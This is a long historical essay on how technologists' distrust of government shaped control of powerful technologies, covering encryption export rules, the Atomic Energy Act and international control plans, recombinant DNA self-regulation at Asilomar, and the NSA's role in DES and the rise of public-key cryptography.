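# How technologists' distrust of government shaped the control of powerful technologies, from the atomic bomb to AI

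## What technologists distrusted about government, and what it means to control a technology

People who built some of the most powerful technologies of the past eighty years have often doubted that governments should control them. Physicists expressed this doubt after the atomic bomb, and cryptographers, internet engineers and the inventors of cryptocurrency did so later. It is now part of the dispute over who should control artificial intelligence. Distrust of government here means the belief that a state is too incompetent or too likely to abuse its power to control a technology, or that it has no right to do so. Historians and critics disagree about how much this belief mattered, especially whether it determined who gained control and who is held responsible for harm.

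In the mid-1990s the American company Netscape shipped its web browser in two versions. Customers in the United States could have one that protected their messages with a 128-bit encryption key, while customers abroad got one with only 40 secret bits. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export because officials wanted American intelligence to be able to read foreign messages. In 1996 members of the cypherpunks, a mailing list of encryption enthusiasts, debated sending the stronger version overseas as an act of civil disobedience, but they seem to have decided against it.

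Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can restore it. The key is a secret number written in bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the scrambling method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one. A machine making a billion guesses a second would try all 2^40 keys (about 1.1 trillion) in about 18 minutes. It would need about 2.3 years to try all 2^56 keys, though an agency with a thousand such machines would finish in under a day. For 128-bit keys, the single machine would need roughly 10^22 years. A cap on key length therefore limited which eavesdroppers encryption could stop, and a 40-bit key stopped very few who had a serious computer.

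### Four different doubts

Opponents of the export rule had different reasons. Some doubted the government's competence. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published papers, so in their view the rule cost American firms sales without stopping anyone. Dave Karpf, a political scientist who read 25 years of the technology magazine Wired cover to cover, described a general version of this complaint to Hendrix (2022) in *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley*. Technologists of the 1990s talked about "internet time", a pace of change so fast that outsiders could not follow it. Karpf interprets the phrase as a plea against regulation by people who did not understand the subject. He grants that it was partly true, since rules written for the internet of 2001 would have made little sense once Wi-Fi spread a few years later. But he says the internet changed much less after about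 2010, while its promoters kept talking about internet time.

Other opponents thought officials understood encryption perfectly well and wanted to read people's mail. That is a doubt about present motives.

People who fully trust the present government can still doubt future ones. Frank Church, the senator who led an inquiry into the intelligence agencies, warned on television in August 1975 that if a dictator ever took charge, the existing eavesdropping capacity could be turned on Americans, and they would have no way to fight back. Finally, some people denied that governments had any right to rule in this area, however able or honest they were. John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, took that position in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace".

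These doubts call for different remedies. Better-qualified regulators would satisfy someone who worries only about competence, and courts, warrants and inspectors partly address worries about motives. Neither remedy helps much against a future government that can repeal the warrant law and keep the technology, so people with that fear tend to oppose building it at all. No reform would satisfy someone who denies that the government has the right to rule.

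### Where the distrust came from

In computing, distrust of authority predates the scandals that later seemed to justify it. *Hackers* (Levy, 2010), a history first published in 1984, describes the unwritten code of the students who used the TX-0 computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the late 1950s. They believed that access to computers should be unlimited, that all information should be free, and that people should "mistrust authority" and promote decentralisation. They based this partly on how computers work. A computer stalls if one part cannot get information from another, and the hackers thought any system, including a human one, would benefit from the same free flow of information.

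Government was only one of the institutions they distrusted. "Bureaucracies, whether corporate, government, or university, are flawed systems," Levy wrote, summarizing their view, and the bureaucracy they disliked most was a company, IBM. Its big machines stood behind ropes, and users handed over punched cards and waited for an operator to run them. Self-interest also played a part, because the TX-0 gave young men who had often been outcasts control of a million-dollar machine, and they distrusted anyone who might limit that control. They also raided storerooms at night for parts and did not consider this stealing.

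National politics then gave technologists more reason to distrust government. The Vietnam War turned students against laboratories that took military money. President Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 over the Watergate scandal, in which he and his aides covered up their side's part in a break-in at the opposition's offices. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, the share of respondents who trusted Washington to do right most of the time fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to little more than a third in 1974. Technologists who distrusted the government in the late 1970s shared that view with many other Americans.

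Church's committee, which reported in 1976, found that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign signals, had obtained millions of private telegrams over nearly three decades. It also found that the Central Intelligence Agency had opened and photographed more than 200,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. After that, people who doubted the government's motives could cite the Senate's own findings. But the findings also weakened the case for trusting companies more than the state, because three telegraph companies had secretly handed over the telegrams.

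The West Coast counterculture supplied the hope that computers could help people escape regimentation. In the early 1960s, computers had stood for regimentation and the Cold War. Turner (2006), in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, traced how they came to stand for the hippies' communal ideals instead, and gave much of the credit to Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968. Turner says Brand's network of journalists and entrepreneurs brokered a series of meetings between bohemian San Francisco and the technology firms to its south. He also distinguishes two groups often lumped together as "the sixties". The New Left organised, marched and made demands of the state, while the people he calls New Communalists gave up on politics and sought change through consciousness, small communities and good tools. In his account, Silicon Valley drew mainly on the New Communalists.

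### The Californian Ideology and its critics

If the early hackers disliked IBM at least as much as Washington, we need to explain why so many of their successors came to see private business as the alternative to the state. *The Californian Ideology*, first published in 1995 by the British media theorists Barbrook and Cameron, is the best-known attempt. It starts in May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters occupying People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. Within thirty years the heirs of both sides shared an ideology, united by hostility to the state, which the New Left disliked for funding the military and the New Right disliked for interfering with markets.

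Barbrook and Cameron linked the anti-government creed to the working conditions of skilled programmers and engineers, who had good pay and considerable freedom but worked on fixed-term contracts with no security. These workers could not challenge the market they lived by, but they resented anyone in authority who encroached on their autonomy, and the creed let them keep both attitudes. Barbrook and Cameron contrasted this creed with the industry's history of government support. The internet depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years, and defence budgets had subsidised successive generations of computers. When Japanese firms threatened the American microchip market, Californian libertarians joined a state-sponsored cartel.

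The essay was a polemic inspired in part by Marx and Engels, as its surviving author discussed with Schneider in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023). Its account of the history of public funding holds up well, but its claim about what a whole class of workers believed is based on magazines and famous people.

The American philosopher Langdon Winner called the outlook cyberlibertarianism and placed it more firmly on the right, describing it as enthusiasm for digital life combined with right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom and economics. In Jacobin's *Cyberlibertarians’ Digital Deletion of the Left* (2013), David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture, argued that people who thought of themselves as left-wing spread the same politics whenever they treated government as an enemy of democracy and did not challenge corporate power. His main example was the defeat of two American copyright-enforcement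 bills, SOPA and PIPA. Activists celebrated it as a win for freedom, and Google had supported the campaign against the bills. His later book, quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Cyberlibertarianism*, defined cyberlibertarianism as the belief that digital technology is, or should be, beyond the control of elected governments. Golumbia pointed out that these are different claims, since there is no need to insist that governments must not regulate the internet if they cannot.

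That observation is useful outside his own argument, but the theory around it is loose. His definition is wide enough to include people who reject libertarianism, so it is hard to test against what people say they believe. A review in Logos, *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, called the ideology he described "nebulous". In *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, Thomas Streeter disputed the economics the label implies. He thought an important part of the internet's libertarianism came from a romantic picture of the individual as explorer and artist, which has little to do with the calculating consumer of conservative economic theory. Turner's communalists fit this romantic picture better than they fit Winner's description.

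### What founders told a survey

For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra put the question to 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, in February 2017. Of these, 691 (16%) replied, and the paper analysed only the 603 who were American citizens or residents.

Few of the technologists surveyed were libertarians. Only 23.5% wanted a society where government provides nothing except defence and policing, compared with 43.8% of Democrats and 62.5% of Republicans in the general public. Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 82% favoured universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. Their views on regulation resembled those of Republican donors. 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis.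 When offered four combinations of policies on redistribution and regulation, 60.1% chose a government that taxes the wealthy for social programmes and does not tightly regulate business. They also tended to doubt government's competence at running programmes for the poor.

Broockman and colleagues then tested whether the founders' views reflected principle or self-interest. They asked some founders whether Uber's higher fares at busy times were fair, and 93% said yes. Among other founders, 96% said it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays, though most of the public thought it unfair. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies, by about the same margin as for drones and internet data. Computer science students at Stanford already leaned toward the founders' views more than biology students did.

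The authors conclude that values matter as well as money, and the florist example is good evidence for this. But the regulation questions were about business, so they measure distrust of government as a market regulator far better than fear of government surveillance. Founders may also hold different views from the engineers and scientists they employ.

### What it means to control a technology

Control is the practical power to decide who may build, use, see or stop a technology. Governments have several ways of getting it.

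| Lever | How a government uses it | An American example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Forbids people to share knowledge | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted data on the design of atomic weapons |
| Licences | Makes permission a condition of operating | Companies need a federal licence to run an imaging satellite |
| Export rules | Stops goods, software or knowledge leaving without permission | The State Department restricted strong encryption |
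| Standards | Endorses one design, which others then adopt | A federal standard of 1977 set a 56-bit encryption key |
| Purchasing | Steers an industry as its main customer | Federal programmes bought nearly all early integrated circuits |
| Ownership of infrastructure | Sets terms for using what it owns or pays for | The National Science Foundation limited commercial traffic on the network backbone it funded |
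| Liability | Decides who pays for harm | The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what nuclear operators owe after an accident |

Governments lose these means of control in different ways. Secrecy fails once enough outsiders work out what is being kept secret, and the state loses its influence as a buyer when private customers buy more than it does.

Control that a government lacks or gives up may be private, held by a company or non-profit under its own rules or contracts, or decentralised, spread over so many parties that none can decide alone. Accountability is separate from control. It exists where an identifiable party must explain its decisions and others can make that party correct or pay for harm. A company or a state can have control without accountability, as the NSA did during the decades when it received copies of telegrams.

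### Four explanations to test

When a government does lose control of a technology, the technology's makers tend to cite their distrust of government as the reason. This explanation is most convincing when they gave up money or risked prosecution, and when they resisted control by companies as strongly as control by government.

Companies often make the same arguments against government out of commercial interest. Netscape wanted to sell its better browser abroad, whatever its programmers thought about the state. One sign of a commercial motive is that the opposition ends when government involvement becomes profitable, as it did with the chipmakers who welcomed a government-backed cartel.

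Governments have also given control away as a matter of policy. If officials proposed the transfer, chose the private recipient and wrote the terms, the technologists' distrust may not have caused the transfer, even if the officials welcomed it.

The last rival explanation is that control depends on how easily a technology can be copied. Anyone can duplicate encryption software at almost no cost, while producing enriched uranium requires a large industrial plant. If this explanation is right, states would lose control of the software and keep control of the uranium, regardless of how much the people who made them trusted the government.

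## 1945 to 1978: atomic scientists ask for civilian control, and biologists regulate themselves

The American government owned the atomic bomb outright in 1945. The Army had paid for the research, built the plants and supervised the scientists through the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the weapon. Most of the scientists had put up with Army secrecy because of the war, and they expected the secrecy to end with it. In October they learned that the War Department wanted Congress to continue the secrecy in peacetime.

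### The May-Johnson bill

Lawyers working for the War Department wrote the bill, named after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. It would have given a commission sole custody of uranium and other raw materials, and of all plants, technical information and patents. A full-time administrator and deputy would have done the daily work. According to *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a history by the National WWII Museum, the president could in some circumstances have appointed military officers to both posts. The penalty for breaking the security rules would have been up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, though the museum gives the prison term as five years.

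Scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, objected that the commission would not be accountable. In their petition, they called the commission and its administrator "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because the people making policy could also classify the facts that a critic would need. Their slogan, as Wellerstein recounts in *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012), was that there was "no secret to be kept". They argued that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, so secrecy would delay a rival only slightly and would slow American science. But Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, found the bill acceptable, although Oppenheimer had misgivings.

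May allowed a single day of hearings, on 9 October. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and other opponents went to Washington to lobby Congress. Scientists from several sites founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The group, now the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade-union federation supported the campaign. According to Time's *The Guilty Men*, some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

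May granted a second hearing on 18 October, and Truman later withdrew his support for the bill. The scientists had help inside the government. The War Department had sent the bill to Congress without clearing it with the Bureau of the Budget, and John Snyder, a Truman official, complained that it neglected peaceful uses. Senator Arthur Vandenberg also delayed it with a parliamentary manoeuvre. The scientists' protests probably mattered mainly because they gave these other opponents time and a reason to act.

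### What the scientists won and lost

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill in December 1945 that put civilians in charge. According to *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought the bill's security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. In February 1946, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information, and senators tightened the bill. They renamed one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

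The scientists got civilian control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five full-time commissioners whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The act directed the AEC to support independent research and to supply researchers with fissionable material, meaning plutonium or enriched uranium, in amounts too small for a bomb. No private person or company could own such material. A liaison committee for the armed forces could take its objections to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could then appeal to the president.

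The scientists lost badly on secrecy. The Act created a legal category, restricted data, that covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. The scientists had objected to long prison sentences, but the Act allowed the death penalty, if a jury recommended it, for anyone who disclosed such data in order to injure the United States. Someone who only had reason to believe the data would be used that way could get ten years. The FBI had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people seeking access. The National WWII Museum says restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed, which is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, called the final bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in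 The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

It was unclear what restricted data covered. In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, tried to work out its design from published papers and the government's own technical history. Wellerstein writes that their draft book included implosion, a way of setting off a bomb by squeezing its core from all sides, which was still secret. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, advised the War Department not to comment, since asking for a specific cut would reveal what was sensitive. Groves still insisted that the scientists remove implosion, and they agreed. When the Atomic Energy Act took effect in January 1947, officials worried that work private citizens did from public sources might count as restricted data.

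The Pennsylvania group showed that outsiders could reconstruct some of the secret knowledge. But they had no way to make plutonium or enriched uranium, and the government owned the plants that did.

Civilian control also brought less accountability than the petitioners had hoped. In 1954 the AEC took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a closed hearing. The commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, a conflict that helped persuade Congress to abolish it in 1974. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces regained custody of nearly all the weapons from the Eisenhower administration onward, though they still needed presidential authority to use them.

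### A plan for international ownership

Many atomic scientists thought that any national monopoly, civilian or military, would start an arms race. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to study the alternatives. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its only physicist. Earlier campaigns to place air power under international control had failed. *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, a history by Waqar Zaidi reviewed in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), covers those campaigns as well as atomic energy.

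Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began by rejecting a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban. Peaceful atomic energy and bombs require much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with its plants. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors. The group doubted that good scientists would take such dreary jobs, and expected an agency that did no research of its own to fall behind the people it was inspecting.

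They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run everything dangerous. It would start by surveying the world's uranium deposits and taking over the mines, because no other natural material could sustain a chain reaction. It would also run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could run research reactors and, later, power stations under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which would need difficult purification before anyone could use it in a bomb. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from licensed stations.

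Under these rules, opening a uranium mine would be a violation whatever the owner planned to do with the ore. Other countries would not have to guess at a government's intentions, and they would have time to respond. The consultants wanted the Authority's plants spread among countries because they did not expect guards to stop a government from seizing the plants on its own soil. If one did, its rivals would have similar plants to fall back on.

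The United States would give up its monopoly in stages. It would share some theoretical knowledge during the negotiations, industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and information on building the bomb last. It could keep making bombs until a date that Barnard and colleagues left open. They admitted that the order and timing of these steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan.

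The timing did become one of the main obstacles. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, refused to give up the veto and wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before any system of control began. The Americans would not disarm until controls worked, and the Soviets would not open their territory while the United States had the only bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

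Historians still argue about whether Baruch's additions mattered. Stalin already had a bomb programme, which tested its first weapon in August 1949, and he may never have intended to give it up. Even while Congress was still considering the May-Johnson bill, Time's *In a Locked Room* reported doubts that the Soviets would ever agree to "international snooping".

Later agreements left the plants under national control and relied on inspectors after all. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, out of dozens that could have. In the 1960s, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states would have them by the following decade. Vermeer finds that knowledge is much harder to govern than physical assets, which fits the explanation that control depends on how easily a technology can be copied.

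### Biologists pause their own work

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy such DNA as they multiplied. No army controlled this work, and university laboratories could do it with modest equipment.

Scientists in the field raised the first alarm. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called to warn him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or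 the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but researchers appear to have observed it.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, urged them to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on physical barriers and careful workers.

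The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on open benches |
| P2 | Restricted access and warning signs, with safety cabinets for work that produced a lot of airborne droplets |
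| P3 | Controlled entry, inward airflow and safety cabinets |
| P4 | A sealed, isolated facility with airlocks, showers and a change of clothes |

A separate scale rated the bacteria. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than about one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA alive outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals and people. Researchers could trade one kind of protection for the other. Work with random pieces of primate DNA needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, while DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates usually needed only P2 with EK2. NIH considered primate DNA more likely to contain viruses that could infect humans. It banned a few experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

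NIH could enforce its rules by withdrawing grants, so they bound the universities it funded but not private companies that took no federal money.

### Cambridge and Congress

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and Harvard biologists argued against each other before the city council. The council asked for a halt to P3 and P4 work and had a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, study the question. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards. The next month the city made the NIH rules, with some additions, binding on every laboratory in Cambridge, including private ones. The outcome should have reassured scientists who feared that public involvement would stop their work.

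But members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that year. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission with a non-scientist majority and would have let towns set stricter rules than the federal ones. Representative Paul Rogers preferred regulation by the federal health department. Some biologists were willing to accept a federal law because it would prevent a patchwork of local ones. Many others opposed legislation, partly because they doubted that Congress could revise a law as fast as the evidence changed.

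Congress had no bills to restrict the biologists' research before it in 1971 or 1974, so fear of legislation does not explain how their caution began. That fear had more influence at Asilomar, where Berg warned that recommendations that looked self-serving would invite the government to impose its own. Lawyers also told the meeting that laboratories could be liable if workers fell ill. By 1977 biologists were openly trying to defeat or weaken legislation. The American Society for Microbiology lobbied Congress, and 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter against restrictive laws.

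The lobbyists also had new evidence. After specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported that they agreed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be turned into an epidemic pathogen. Two participants objected that his summary made the research sound safer than the meeting's findings supported, because an organism can harm a laboratory worker without causing an epidemic. Cohen also reported that bacteria could recombine DNA from different species inside living cells. Opponents of the bills took this as proof that such recombination already happened in nature, though critics replied that he had set up the conditions artificially.

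Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977, and a narrower House bill died in 1978. Days after Kennedy withdrew his support, the journal *Science* reported that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the NIH rules by using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified while trying to clone the rat insulin gene. The researchers said they had later destroyed the clones.

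The atomic scientists had asked Congress for a stronger civilian authority because the alternative was the Army. The biologists already had a civilian agency that relied on advice from scientists like them, and they feared a commission created by Congress. Some of them also had a financial reason to resist strict laws. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. But commercial interest doesn't explain the 1974 pause well, because the pause delayed work in a highly competitive field.

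### What followed

NIH relaxed the guidelines from late 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only light precautions or were exempt. It invited private companies to comply voluntarily, and many did. Research at American institutions that take no NIH money for such work can still be outside the guidelines unless another agency, a contract or a local law such as Cambridge's requires compliance.

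No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, but patients have been less well protected. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, which lost him federal grants. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which later paid about half a million dollars to settle federal claims over the research. In both cases the government could identify a responsible party and impose a financial cost, partly because it had funded the work.

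About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. They discussed dangers that the 1975 participants had not considered, including mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of life's normal molecules and might evade immune systems. The programme also covered biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had kept off the agenda, along with the ethics of altering human genes. Critics such as Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relationship between science and democracy, had long objected that the 1975 agenda was too narrow. They argued that the scientists had reduced a public question about what biology should be used for to a technical question about laboratory safety, and had then claimed the right to answer it themselves.

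## 1975 to 1991: university cryptographers end the intelligence agencies' monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act made bomb design secret by law. Cryptography, the making of ciphers, stayed secret in the United States without such a law, because before the 1970s hardly anyone outside the military and intelligence agencies worked on it. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, calls this a monopoly in practice. Then banks began to run cash machines over telephone lines. A thief who tapped the line could record the message telling a machine to pay out and replay it until the cash ran out.

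### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set technical standards for the federal government, invited companies to submit a cipher for unclassified government data. It got few replies. After a second request in 1974, it chose a design from IBM, which had already built an encryption system for cash machines, and asked the NSA to check the design's quality. The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), took effect in 1977. Banks also wanted an official standard because, as Froomkin (1995) points out in *The Metaphor Is the Key*, few businesses have the skill to judge a cipher for themselves.

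DES cuts a message into 64-bit blocks and mixes each block with a 56-bit key in sixteen rounds. Each round uses eight lookup tables called S-boxes, which each take in six bits and give out four. NBS published the whole method, but IBM would not explain how it had chosen the values in the tables. An earlier IBM design had used a much longer key, of well over 100 bits. Critics suspected the NSA of shortening the key so that it could try every possible one, and of hiding a "trapdoor" in the S-boxes that would let it skip that search.

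In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a paper design for a machine to do the search, with an estimate of its cost. It would have a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. They allowed $10 a chip and doubled that for power supplies and control circuits, for a total of $20 million. The machine would try all 2^56 keys in about 20 hours and would find the right one in ten hours on average. If its owner spread the cost over five years, finding each key would cost about $5,000. The cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years, so they expected the machine's price to drop to $200,000 within a decade.

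The disputed bits greatly changed how long a search would take. The same machine would try every 48-bit key in under five minutes, but would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key.

Others expected the search to be much harder. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), NBS officials estimated that it would take 17,000 years with their existing machinery. Most participants in a 1976 workshop thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and take two to ten years to build, then six months to ten years to try every key. The committee's staff found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists the staff consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years.

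In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the charge that his agency had weakened the standard "totally false". But according to an internal NSA history that has since become public, the agency had tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56 (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs, who also interviewed Hellman, that the aim had been a cipher that would keep out everyone except a country making a dedicated effort to break it.

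As far as anyone has found, the critics were wrong about the trapdoor. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The key alters both messages of a pair identically as they enter an S-box, so it cancels out when the attacker compares them. Some differences come out of the S-boxes more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use those to work back to the key. The technique needs more than 100 trillion chosen messages to break DES, which makes it useless against DES in practice.

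Coppersmith (1994), one of the IBM designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known the technique by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret because publishing them would have taught the technique to other countries. Coppersmith gives most of the credit to IBM, but the NSA also worked on strengthening the S-boxes. The agency therefore helped protect DES against shortcuts while making it easier to break for anyone who could afford to try every key. It could not easily have cleared itself of suspicion over the S-boxes at the time without revealing the design reasons it wanted to keep secret.

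Diffie and Hellman were right that the DES key was too short, but the price of finding a key fell about ten years later than they had forecast. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that found DES keys in an average of 4.5 days. It cost about $130,000, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES because they had already bought so much equipment for it.

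### How strangers can agree on a secret

With DES, as with every earlier published cipher, sender and receiver had to share a key before they could write to each other privately. For every pair in a group of a thousand people to do so, the group would need 499,500 keys. The usual solution was a central office that shared one key with each member and issued a new key for each conversation. But such an office could read everyone's messages, and a burglar could steal its keys or a court could order it to hand them over.

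In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people could create a shared key while an eavesdropper listened to every word. For example, Alice and Bob might openly agree on the prime number 23 and the base 5. Each picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, divides the result by 23 and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power and divides by 23 again, and the remainder is their shared key.

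| Step | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a secret number | 6 | 15 |
| Raises 5 to that power | 15,625 | 30,517,578,125 |
| Divides by 23 and sends the remainder | 8 | 19 |
| Raises the number received to the secret power | 19^6 = 47,045,881 | 8^15 = 35,184,372,088,832 |
| Divides by 23 and keeps the remainder | 2 | 2 |

They both arrive at 2 because both have in effect raised 5 to the power of 6 × 15, or 90. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. To get the shared number, she has to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8, and with a prime this small she can try all 22 possibilities. With a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knew a practical way to find that power, though a computer could still do Alice and Bob's arithmetic quickly. Alice and Bob can use the shared number as the key to an ordinary cipher such as DES.

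The exchange gives Alice no way to tell whether she is dealing with Bob. An impostor between them could agree on a separate key with each, read their messages and pass them along. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a method, now called RSA, that also provides digital signatures. It gives each person a public key for others to use and a private key to keep secret.

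A small example starts with the primes 3 and 11, which multiply to 33. Bob publishes 33 and the power 3, and keeps the power 7 secret. To send him the number 4, Alice cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Bob raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the number Alice sent. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out Bob's secret power, so real keys use primes large enough to make factoring impractical. Bob can also sign a message by raising it to his secret power, and anyone can check the signature with his public numbers.

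Users of public keys still have to trust someone to vouch that a key belongs to Bob. But an office that only vouches for keys never holds the secrets needed to read the mail. A dishonest office would have to issue false keys, and a user could catch it by comparing keys with a friend.

According to an internal NSA history, Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but the agency still regarded their technique as classified. Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had discovered both methods by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. Two groups reached the same ideas independently, which supports the explanation that control depends on how easily a technology can be copied. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

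### The letter of July 1977

Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to its headquarters that July. He warned that the institute's publications and conferences on cryptography might break the rules on exporting arms. He ended by writing that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

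Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University in October. In a memo asking Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice, Hellman argued that businesses now needed encryption, and that computers carried a remote danger of "police state type surveillance", perhaps without anyone intending it at first. He had also tried to avoid subjects the NSA was working on, but its staff would not tell him what they were.

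Schwartz thought publication was legal. According to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, he also thought that applying the arms rules to research would violate the constitutional right to free speech, but he warned that only a court could settle the question. He said Stanford would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him. Schwartz advised the students not to speak, because a long case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. They stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government took no action.

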